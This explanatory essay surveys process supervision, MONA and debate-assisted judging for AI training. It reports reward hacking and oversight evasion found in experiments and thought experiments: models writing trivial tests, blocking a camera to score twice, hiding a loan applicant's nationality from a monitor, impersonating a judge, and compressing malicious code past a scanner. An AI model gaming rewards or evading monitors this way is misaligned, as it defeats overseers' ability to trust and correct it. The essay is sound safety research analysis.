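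Go also has an unusually good outcome measure. The rules determine who won, a computer can play millions of games, and winning is all that anyone wants from the program. Karpathy calls this kind of reward impossible to game and asks what the equivalent would be for summarizing an article. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing programs did not extend to open-ended problems. They propose basing rewards on measurements from the world. A fitness assistant's reward, for example, might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's feedback would correct the mix over time. But an assistant could improve those numbers without making the user healthier, and some results, such as those of drug trials, take a long time. Outside games, the alternative to an imperfect step judge is often an imperfect outcome measure, and we can't tell from Go which does more harm.

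A judge can confirm that a line in a proof is valid without seeing where it leads. In Go, any legal move is valid, so the judge has to decide whether it is useful, which depends on moves not yet played. Move 37 is therefore better evidence about Byrnes's airplane project, where the value of a step lies in its consequences, than about step labels in math. Even in a project like that, experts' objections may not last. In Google Arts & Culture's account, Fan Hui credits AlphaGo with freeing human players to think differently about the game, so a judge who has seen one strange move succeed may be more willing to approve the next.

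## The case for accepting the limit

Silver and Sutton object to judging actions before anyone knows their results, because it stops an AI from discovering strategies that people undervalue. Some safety researchers favor it for much the same reason, since an AI that can discover strategies nobody understands may discover harmful ones that nobody recognizes as harmful. If people reward only what they understand, training does not encourage the AI to learn either kind. These researchers accept losing some brilliant strategies in return for protection from harmful ones.

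### Rewarding the plan

In 2014, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed training agents on approval. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, draws on conversations with Christiano and describes the version that Byrnes criticized. In this version, the developer rewards the AI for a "plan to accomplish X that looks good to humans", not for accomplishing X.

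Karnofsky argues that rewarding an AI for results can also reward misconduct. Suppose an AI writes a program that quietly corrupts the development environment so that the program seems to perform better than it does. A supervisor who rewards performance will unknowingly reinforce the corruption. An AI rewarded for its plan gains nothing from interfering with the environment. It can still gain by misleading the person who reads the plan, but Karnofsky thinks that person's review is much simpler to protect than everything that might affect a result.

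In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes describes how an AI could take a small, unauthorized step to gain influence or resources, do better at its task because of it, and earn more reward. Over many rounds of training, the steps could become bolder and better hidden. Byrnes thinks Karnofsky's method would prevent this, although he objects to how much it would limit the AI's capabilities. It would not stop an AI that behaves well throughout training and then turns on people when it gets the chance, which Byrnes regards as the harder problem.

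Karnofsky also wants the AI's work to be legible. His example is a request for a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as the best existing one. The AI could produce baffling software and detailed orders for factory workers, with only its past success as a reason to trust them. Or it could explain the engineering so well that people could work out the rest themselves. Rewarding only the second kind of answer means giving up any panel that the AI could design but not explain. Karnofsky accepts that systems trained this way would be less useful, and lists them among "limited AI systems" that might still be powerful enough to improve cybersecurity or help work out how to align later AIs.

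Ought argues that judging actions in advance may make an AI more capable on long tasks whose outcomes aren't available to train on. The limit reduces capability only where a usable measure of results exists.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training algorithm called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They compare the strategies that people understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Much safety research aims to widen the spotlight, while MONA is designed to keep the AI inside the lit area.

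Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the rewards from that point to the end of the episode. If rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less, the action at step t should maximize the average value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … (up to the last step)

Under MONA, the same action should maximize

rₜ + Aₜ

where Aₜ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The optimization is myopic because no later reward appears in the formula. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer looks ahead. All of the AI's incentive to plan therefore comes from what the overseer can foresee.

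As in Karnofsky's version, the overseer scores each action without seeing what it leads to, and the score adjusts only that action. At the next step, the overseer can see the situation that earlier actions produced. If an email gets an angry reply, the overseer can favor an apology next, but the reply doesn't reduce the reward for the email. Farquhar and colleagues exclude step labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which depend on how completed solutions turn out.

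Their coding task shows why it matters that later rewards don't count. A model first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program, which earns reward for passing those tests. The tests earn reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well, and this reward has a tenth of the weight of the program's reward. Here is a simplified example, with γ = 1 and made-up pass rates.

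| Tests the model writes | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit for writing these tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing these tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied and demanding | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favors easy tests because they make the second step easier. MONA gives easy tests the same credit as other tests. The overseer doesn't need to catch the cheat, because the model earns nothing extra in the first step for making the second easier. But MONA doesn't penalize easy tests either, so a model that already preferred them would have no reason to stop unless the overseer's approval favored variety.

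Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. They draw the training setup as a diagram with arrows from each action to the situation it produces, and from each situation to rewards and later situations. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training counts for that action. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later situation and reward, but under MONA they run only through the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a later reward, but it still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is.

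The theorem describes what training rewards, which may differ from what a trained model does. A model could acquire long-term aims in some other way, and Byrnes argues that MONA-style training might even encourage them. An auditor judges a plan partly by its likely consequences, so a model with long-term aims may do well in audits.

### The limit in the formula

MONA can still produce an AI that is better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately predicts how well an expert would do from the situation each action produces, a perfectly trained MONA agent will earn at least as much reward as the expert. This is because the agent picks the best action at every step according to the expert's forecast, whereas an imitator would copy the expert's mistakes. If the approval instead predicts the results of optimal play, MONA finds the optimal policy.

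The limit appears when the forecasts come from an expert who wouldn't know how to continue a strange method. In the earlier three-step example, the forecast falls to 0.1 after the first step of method B, compared with 0.6 after the first step of method A, even though B ends at 0.9. Ordinary training on the changes in the forecast still favors B, but MONA favors A because it compares only the first steps.

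MONA lacks the guarantee that potential-based rewards offer, but giving up that guarantee lets it steer the AI away from methods people want to forbid.

How often it rejects a method like B depends on where the forecast comes from. Farquhar and colleagues list six options, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The right-hand column applies them to B.

| Source of the forecast | Does B's strange first step score well? |
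|---|---|
| How the overseer would finish the task from there | Only if the overseer could finish B |
| What the overseer expects if the AI carries on | If the overseer can see why B would work |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | If the predictor expects B to work |
| The result when the overseer finishes in a simulator | Only if the overseer manages to finish B |
| The result when the AI finishes in a simulator | Yes, if the simulator is accurate |
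| The real result | Yes, as in ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, because people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have devised or carried out. The AI can also explain its action before the overseer scores it. A good explanation of B might raise the forecast from 0.1 to 0.9, but a persuasive explanation of a bad method might too.

As a developer moves down the table, more good strategies become available, but so do more harmful ones, because approval that uses results to recognize unfamiliar successes can also reward unfamiliar cheats. Traders in a prediction market might foresee that a cheat will score well and bid up its price without mentioning that it is a cheat. In a task about loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to pass on the applicant's nationality without a monitor noticing. MONA did not, but the behavior returned when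 approval depended on how a frozen model finished the task.

### What the experiments measured

In the coding experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 short Python problems. The model was already good at such problems, so they left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They ran each method with ten random seeds and checked the programs against better tests that were not used in training.

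The model given ordinary training earned more measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on the separate tests. After about 500 training steps, it was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function.

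Both methods used the same step rewards, so the difference came from whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps. This matters for process supervision in general because the formula success + λ × approval, applied to a whole solution, still rewards a step for its contribution to the final score. Farquhar and colleagues point out that ordinary process supervision favors steps that look good and also lead to a high outcome reward, so a cheat that passes inspection can still be reinforced. A developer who adds step scores to outcome rewards may therefore lose some unfamiliar methods without gaining the protection that MONA offers in return.

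The second experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is meant to push only one box into the hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each move, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera's view with one box and then get both into the hole, which earns it another point for a few extra moves.

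The approval came from a policy that always behaved as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from training data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and adds a test in which a learned model gave the approval.

| Behavior | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
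| Pushes in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it out of the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behavior from scratch. MONA therefore does more than keep the agent from discovering the cheat. It can also remove a bad habit when the approval clearly favors something else, which partly answers the worry about easy tests in the coding task.

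They also varied the training horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agent is trained to optimize. MONA uses a horizon of one step, and ordinary training uses the whole episode. Longer horizons made camera-blocking more common. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave strong performance with no cheating. With no approval at all, agents with short horizons mostly failed at the task, though they cheated less than agents with very noisy approval.

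A developer could in principle choose a horizon long enough for competence but too short for cheating. When Farquhar and colleagues made the camera harder to block, longer horizons became safe. But choosing such a horizon requires knowing how many steps the shortest cheat takes, and nobody is likely to know that outside a toy world. A longer horizon also doesn't always improve performance. In one example that Farquhar and colleagues construct, looking one step ahead earns a total of 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91.

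Random noise is a mild test of an imperfect overseer. Heath's learned approval is closer to an overseer that people might have to use. Heath trained two simple models to predict intended and hacked behavior, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent never blocked the camera but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This may be weak evidence about the limit, because Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setup once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought back the cheating.

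These experiments are good evidence that MONA removes an incentive to cheat over several steps. They are weak evidence about how much it limits performance, because neither task had an excellent strategy that the overseer would have failed to recognize. In the grid world, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task, and in the coding task, the right answer was ordinary Python. Measuring that limit would require a task in which unfamiliar methods are better and an overseer who doesn't know them.

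### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that training an AI with MONA, which prevents it from learning harmful strategies that its overseer can't understand, also prevents it from learning incomprehensible strategies "that happen to be very good". They think AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way. They describe a trade-off between an AI's capacity for "novel excellence" and the strength of the evidence that its actions will do good.

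MONA also does nothing about reward hacking within a single step. In the coding task, the model could write a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues consider such cheats easier to detect and prevent than those spread over several steps, and advise developers to keep each step small enough to judge accurately. For a very capable AI, those steps might be very small. An overseer would then have to decide whether a tiny action helps a large project, and Byrnes expects approval in advance to fail in such cases.

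In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend training the AI systems of the time with MONA. They thought developers could probably detect and fix reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm, so developers should improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare, disguised failures and doesn't trust its monitor to catch them all.

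They expect monitoring to become insufficient because training against a monitor can teach an AI to evade it. They imagine an AI trained to make money that discovers it can send phishing emails carrying ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, and the developer penalizes the AI. With ordinary training, the AI might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA would reward compression only if it also made the action look better to the overseer. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

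### When the exchange is fair

The exchange can be put in a simple form. Suppose ordinary training finds a strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. If the strategy is good, it is worth G more than the best strategy the overseer does understand. If it is harmful, it costs L, and the chance of harm is h. On average, giving it up is worthwhile when

h × L > (1 − h) × G

If one such strategy in 100 is harmful, the harm would have to be more than 99 times the gain. If half are harmful, the harm only has to be larger than the gain.

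The risk depends on the share of harmful strategies among those that training finds, which can be much higher than their share among unfamiliar strategies in general. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 unfamiliar strategies are real improvements, the best of which scores 95%, and the other is a cheat that scores 100%. A thorough search for the highest score will select the cheat, and a better optimizer is more likely to find it. In Go, an unfamiliar strategy that wins is a good one, so MONA would only make the program weaker. In the coding task, the model could inflate its own score, and it learned to do so under ordinary training.

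The case for accepting the limit depends first on whether the AI can influence the measure of its success. The case looks weak for chip design, Uesato and colleagues' example, because engineers can measure a chip's power consumption after the AI has finished, and the layout can do little to affect the meter. An AI that runs a business for profit can affect its customers, its accounts and the people who review its work, so a high score is much weaker evidence that its strategy is good.

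The size of the harm and whether it can be undone also matter. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful strategies before they do damage reduces the average harm to a hundredth, as long as the developer doesn't train the AI against the monitor. That is a good reason to prefer monitoring when mistakes are easy to fix, but a much weaker one when a single missed case could be catastrophic, because no later improvement would make up for it.

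A good strategy that MONA rejects isn't necessarily lost. People may come to appreciate it later, as they did with move 37, and approve it next time. But they learned the value of that move by watching it succeed, and MONA keeps observed success out of the reward. If overseers approve whatever has scored well before, they will also approve successful cheats. To avoid this, overseers would have to work out why a strange strategy succeeded before rewarding it, and for some strategies that could take years.

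## The case that better judges can raise the limit

If overseers need years to work out why a strange strategy succeeds, one response is to make them better judges. On this view, the limit is real, but it depends on what judges can recognize, which can improve. Developers could ask judges easier questions or give them help, and judges might also learn from the AI they supervise.

### Splitting a task into smaller judgments

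Ought's essay, by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, starts with work that people trust before seeing the results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. They could not have launched thousands of telescopes and kept the designs that worked. Thirty-year forecasts and many policy decisions are similar, because their outcomes arrive too late to train on, or never arrive. Outcome supervision can't teach an AI these tasks, so even imperfect judges of individual steps can extend what it learns to do.

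As one example of splitting a long task into short pieces, Ought describes a review of the evidence on whether iron supplements would help or harm a particular person. The reviewer first defines the question (what kind of iron, what benefit, how to decide) and searches for candidate papers. For each study, they check whether it addresses the question in similar people, whether it is a randomized trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. They drop any study that fails a check and summarize the rest. If none are left, they broaden the question and search again.

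Someone who can't tell whether an AI's conclusion about iron is right may still notice that the AI mistook a survey for a randomized trial. The procedure can also work despite wrongly rejecting some good studies, because the others remain, whereas a proof fails if any line is removed.

But the procedure can also exclude a valid method. Suppose the best evidence came from comparing people who inherited genes for high iron levels with people who didn't. This isn't a randomized trial, so a judge who applied the checks perfectly would reject it. Ought treats splitting a task as another subtask that the AI could do itself, so the AI could propose a different check for genetic studies. Someone would then have to judge whether the new check was sound, which takes more knowledge of statistics than applying it. Splitting leaves judges with many easy questions and a few hard ones about the plan, and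 unfamiliar methods are likely to raise the hard ones.

Ought accepts that a whole system trained on results would almost always score better on any one metric, but it describes compromises. For example, an AI that advises on business decisions could propose actions that look good to a supervisor in advance, and a predictor that nobody understands could choose among those that look about equally good. This could allow a method that the judge finds slightly odd to be chosen, but not method B from the earlier example, whose steps scored far lower than A's.

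### Giving the judge help

The most direct way to get better judgments is to use more expert judges and give them more time. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), four AI systems attempted ten research-level math problems, and two or three independent referees checked each of the 39 solutions. On some problems the systems produced novel arguments that differed from the human solutions, which suggests that experts with enough time can follow an unfamiliar argument. But a training run requires scores for far more steps than referees could read, so researchers have tried using AI to help weaker judges.

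A critic is a model that examines a step or a solution and reports any flaws to the judge. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Debate is meant to help the judge choose correctly without having to find the flaws alone. It assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for flaws.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic during reinforcement learning. A model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve competition-style math problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. It voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct, and the share of votes in favor was the reward. In the version with a critic, the model being trained also wrote critiques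 of its own solutions, and each critique was rewarded with the share of votes against the solution.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the known answer | 77.3% |

Even without a critic, the trained model became better than its judge at solving the problems, so the judge's ability didn't limit the model's. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the unaided judge and the answer check. This was only two percentage points, but the difference grew later in training. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated it, and its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

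The judge in this experiment scored final answers, so the results provide little evidence about step scores. In a separate test without a critic, Kenton and colleagues had the model write its solutions in numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower and then dropped quickly.

The critic is also rewarded for getting correct solutions rejected, which is a danger for unfamiliar methods. Early in training, its critiques often acknowledged that a solution was right. Later they rarely did, even when the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and some raised trivial objections to the wording of the problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques because, in early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time.

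Critics have mostly helped judges reject bad answers, but the claimed limit comes from judges rejecting good ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured both errors. Stronger models answered 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and weaker models judged the answers, either with a critic or with only the answering model's defense. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. Those judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often but rejected correct ones about as often as they did without the critic. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception, since it tended to reject correct answers and its largest shift was toward accepting them. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the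 judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and adding it made no difference.

Some assistance does lead people to accept more good work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases one requirement at a time, much as Ought recommends. An AI assistant raised their average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, and for one category of minor errors the improvement came from a 13-point rise in correct acceptances. But the reviewers knew from the legal requirements what to look for, and a judge of a novel method lacks that guidance.

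A closer parallel is a judge who starts with a mistaken belief. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The topics were little-known scientific and technological ones, and the experiments were arranged so that about half the people began with a false general belief. In one experiment, people chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, whether true or false, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

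This adds to the worry that under MONA, an AI could talk its overseer into approving a bad action, at least if nobody contests the explanation. Debate did better, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so rewards from such judges would be very noisy. The weaker AI judges, which would be much cheaper to use in training, mostly gained little from debate, and some got worse.

Evidence about critiques of individual steps is thinner and less encouraging. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to criticize each step of its reasoning as it went. One version marked only 11% of steps as wrong when about 20% were, and using the critiques as step rewards gave no robust gains.

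### Teaching judges an unfamiliar method

A method stops being unfamiliar once the judge has learned it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas that AlphaZero had developed by playing against itself (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

First they had to find the ideas. For any position, AlphaZero's network computes thousands of numbers, called activations, and its search compares many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a list of weights on those numbers, written v. They looked for weights that gave AlphaZero's preferred continuation a score at least as high as a worse continuation at every move t:

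v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the better and worse continuations. Among the weights that met this condition, they chose those with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero. For concepts about avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

They then applied two filters to the candidates. First, a concept had to be teachable. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether that version improved on new ones. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, a concept had to be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

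Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would play.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
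| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 25% of the puzzles to solving 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample is tiny and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for counterintuitive moves rather than the particular concepts. That would still help a step judge, who might then be slower to mark down a strange step.

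The grandmasters had good reason to study AlphaZero's moves because they knew how strongly it played. In a field where an AI has no such record, a judge would have to decide whether its strange examples were worth learning from or wrong. The same kind of teaching could also make a harmful method look familiar to the judge.

### What better judges may still miss

Chess endgame tables suggest that some knowledge has no short explanation, and a judge may never learn it. Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. They discarded 97.6% of the candidate concepts, but that figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people, because many candidates could have been familiar concepts or patterns that applied to a single position.

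Other work on chess programs suggests a partial overlap with human thinking. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be found in the program's network, although it was trained without human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

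The grandmasters improved by studying examples without any verbal explanation, so people may be able to learn a method that has no short explanation. But a judge who has learned to recognize AlphaZero's kind of move without knowing why it works is predicting what the AI would do, and can't check its reasons. Such a judge's approval gives less protection against harmful strategies.

Splitting a task into separately judged steps can also hide why a method works. In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated it to that same square. A few moves later it traded its queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 on the usual scale. The sacrifice leaves AlphaZero's side better only because the pawn has advanced; otherwise its position would be lost. A judge who scored the moves separately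 would probably see a pointless detour and then a blunder. Scoring the whole sequence would solve this, but it would mean abandoning the short, independent pieces that Ought's proposal relies on.

A judge can also share the assistant's errors or pick them up from it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's plan was unsafe or its statement was deceptive. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, groups of three unaided people were right 36.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 20.6% when people saw up to three answers suggested by Sonnet, with reasons. In a second method, Gemini split each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about, and accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. With assistance, people did better on questions that the AI got right,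 so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

These comparisons between conditions were not a controlled test of cause and effect, but both methods showed the same pattern. That pattern is bad for novel methods, because an assistant that wrongly dismisses a valid step may persuade the judge to reject it. A second AI is only a partial remedy; Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped more with each other than with people's.

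In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of AI-written sentences with help from different AI assistants. People relied too heavily on an assistant that gave its own verdict and confidence, but not on one that showed only search results and quotations. An AI checker alone was right on 87.7% of sentences. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people with the evidence-only assistant judged the sentences the checker was least confident about. As the raters improved with practice, though, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that steered them toward an answer made them worse.

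## Whether step judges reject valid but unfamiliar reasoning

How much judges need to improve depends on how often they reject valid steps now. The claim that process supervision limits novel reasoning also requires judges to reject valid unfamiliar methods more often than valid familiar ones, since random false rejections mostly slow training down. Researchers have measured judges' error rates many times, but mostly on ordinary solutions. Little of the evidence concerns unfamiliar reasoning, and most of that is indirect.

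### How often judges reject correct solutions

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to math problems ranging from grade-school (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Annotators with doctoral-level expertise marked the first wrong step in each solution or judged the solution correct. An error could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification that affected the solution's validity. The benchmark kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five agreed on it, which excluded about 30% of solutions.

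A step judge then attempts the same task and gets one score for the share of correct solutions in which it accepts every step and another for the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first error. Many papers, including *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), combine the two into an F1 score, which doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report both scores in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained PRMs on several kinds of step labels and compared them with general language models prompted to act as judges.

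| Judge | Correct solutions accepted, GSM8K | Correct solutions accepted, OlympiadBench | First errors found, GSM8K | First errors found, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, human labels (PRM800K) | 95.3% | 87.3% | 53.1% | 35.7% |
| PRM, labels from a language model | 99.0% | 97.1% | 44.0% | 24.7% |
| PRM, completion labels (their own data) | 91.2% | 41.3% | 62.3% | 12.7% |
| PRM, completion labels (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 95.9% | 93.8% | 46.4% | 7.4% |
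| o1-mini, prompted | 97.9% | 95.6% | 88.9% | 80.2% |

The highest false rejection rate is in the third row, where a PRM rejected 59% of correct solutions on OlympiadBench, compared with 8.8% on GSM8K. Longer solutions give a judge more chances to make a mistake, but length explains little of this difference. Correct solutions averaged 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench. If false rejections were independent across steps, the PRM rejected about 1.8% of valid steps on GSM8K and 9.7% on OlympiadBench.

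The PRM in the fourth row accepted 93.8% of correct olympiad-level solutions but found only 7.4% of first errors, so it was accepting almost everything. Acceptance rates therefore have to be read together with error detection. This PRM's labels came from the same general method as those in the third row, so completion labels don't always produce an overly strict judge.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. One cause is that the training data has more positive labels than negative ones, because even a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error. A PRM that relies on plausibility might also reject valid steps that look odd, but high scores for wrong steps don't show that it does.

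OpenAI's o1-mini did well at both finding errors and accepting correct solutions, so a better judge can improve on both. But a judge that finds more errors doesn't necessarily reject fewer correct solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, found 61.4% of first errors on OlympiadBench but rejected 45.4% of correct solutions. These judges all date from 2024 or early 2025, and the best models are now much stronger, so the higher rejection rates in the table probably overstate how often today's best judges reject ordinary correct work.

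Human experts make this mistake too, and the annotators' disagreements give a rough idea of how often. At least one of the first three annotators had marked an error in 19.9% of the Omni-MATH solutions that ended up with a "correct" label. Counting the fourth and fifth opinions, about 8% of the individual verdicts on these solutions were rejections that the majority overruled, compared with about 1.5% on GSM8K.

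Zheng and colleagues gave those experts reference solutions because the experts had hesitated when they weren't sure of the right approach. An expert judging an unfamiliar method without a reference solution would probably make more mistakes.

### What these tests miss

*ProcessBench* does not separate familiar methods from unfamiliar ones. The solutions came from language models available in 2024, and most of them probably used standard techniques. The 30% of solutions that the team discarded may include some of the hardest to follow. Annotators also counted missing justifications as errors, so they could label a correct step wrong if they thought it needed more explanation. A judge that rejected that step would then get credit for finding an error.

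A direct test would use pairs of valid solutions to the same problem, one standard and one unusual, with similar lengths and levels of detail. If a judge accepted 95% of the standard solutions and 60% of the unusual ones, that would strongly support the claim that process supervision limits novel reasoning. If it accepted 95% of each, the 5% it rejected would be ordinary error.

Another benchmark, *PRMBench*, has a category called multi-solution consistency that comes closer to testing this. *R-PRM* (2025) describes it as testing whether a judge can handle several valid solutions to one problem. But a second valid solution can be as conventional as the first, so a good score wouldn't show that a judge can recognize a new method.

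Some criteria penalize valid reasoning by design. *PRMBench* (2025) treats redundancy as a flaw and instructs a language model to create examples by inserting steps that could be removed without affecting the solution's correctness. A judge that does well on these examples penalizes valid steps for being unnecessary. This is reasonable for a finished proof, but during exploration, a step that looks unnecessary may turn out to be useful later.

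*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) includes a stricter example. One of its prompts instructs a model checking solutions to require certainty, and lists "let us assume" among the phrases a solution should avoid. A proof by contradiction normally begins with such an assumption. Both examples show that a judge can reject a valid method while following its instructions, though neither shows how often this happens.

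### Backtracking

The best evidence that PRMs reject an unfamiliar style of reasoning concerns backtracking. Reasoning models often make a mistake and then correct it. Given the equation 3(x + 2) = 21, a model might write "3x + 2 = 21. No, the 2 has to be multiplied too, so 3x + 6 = 21" and then solve the equation correctly. Conventional PRM training data leaves out everything after the first error, so it contains no correct steps that follow a wrong one.

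*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) tested three PRMs on two sets of solutions that all reached the correct answer. One set contained no errors. In the other, each solution included wrong steps that the model later corrected.

| PRM | Error-free solutions judged correct | Self-corrected solutions judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
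| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The second column mixes justified and unjustified rejections. A self-corrected solution contains a wrong step, which a judge should mark. But a PRM may also reject the valid steps that follow, including the correction itself, which is a problem for the model being trained. If the solution's score is the minimum or product of its step scores, even a perfect judge would give it a low score because of the original mistake.

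Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy on individual steps, using 800 solutions that they labeled using both OpenAI's o1 model and manual annotation. The Math-Shepherd and Skywork PRMs accepted only 38% and 35% of the correct steps. The Qwen PRM accepted 97%, but more than a third of the steps it accepted were wrong.

They then trained a new PRM on labels that marked a step as wrong if it built on an earlier mistake, and as correct if it fixed the mistake or started a new, error-free approach. This PRM accepted 81% of the correct steps, and 85% of the steps it accepted were correct. On a set of 500 MATH problems, it chose the right answer from 64 attempts 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best.

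This is good evidence that PRMs can reject valid reasoning because their training data left out its style. It also suggests that adding that style to the data can reduce the problem. But backtracking is new only to the PRM, since students and mathematicians do it all the time. Developers can therefore collect millions of examples of it, which they can't do for a method that nobody has discovered. Even the easier problem of judging backtracking persists in some recent work. The main analysis in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which proposes a new way to train PRMs, covers only reasoning without reflection or backtracking.

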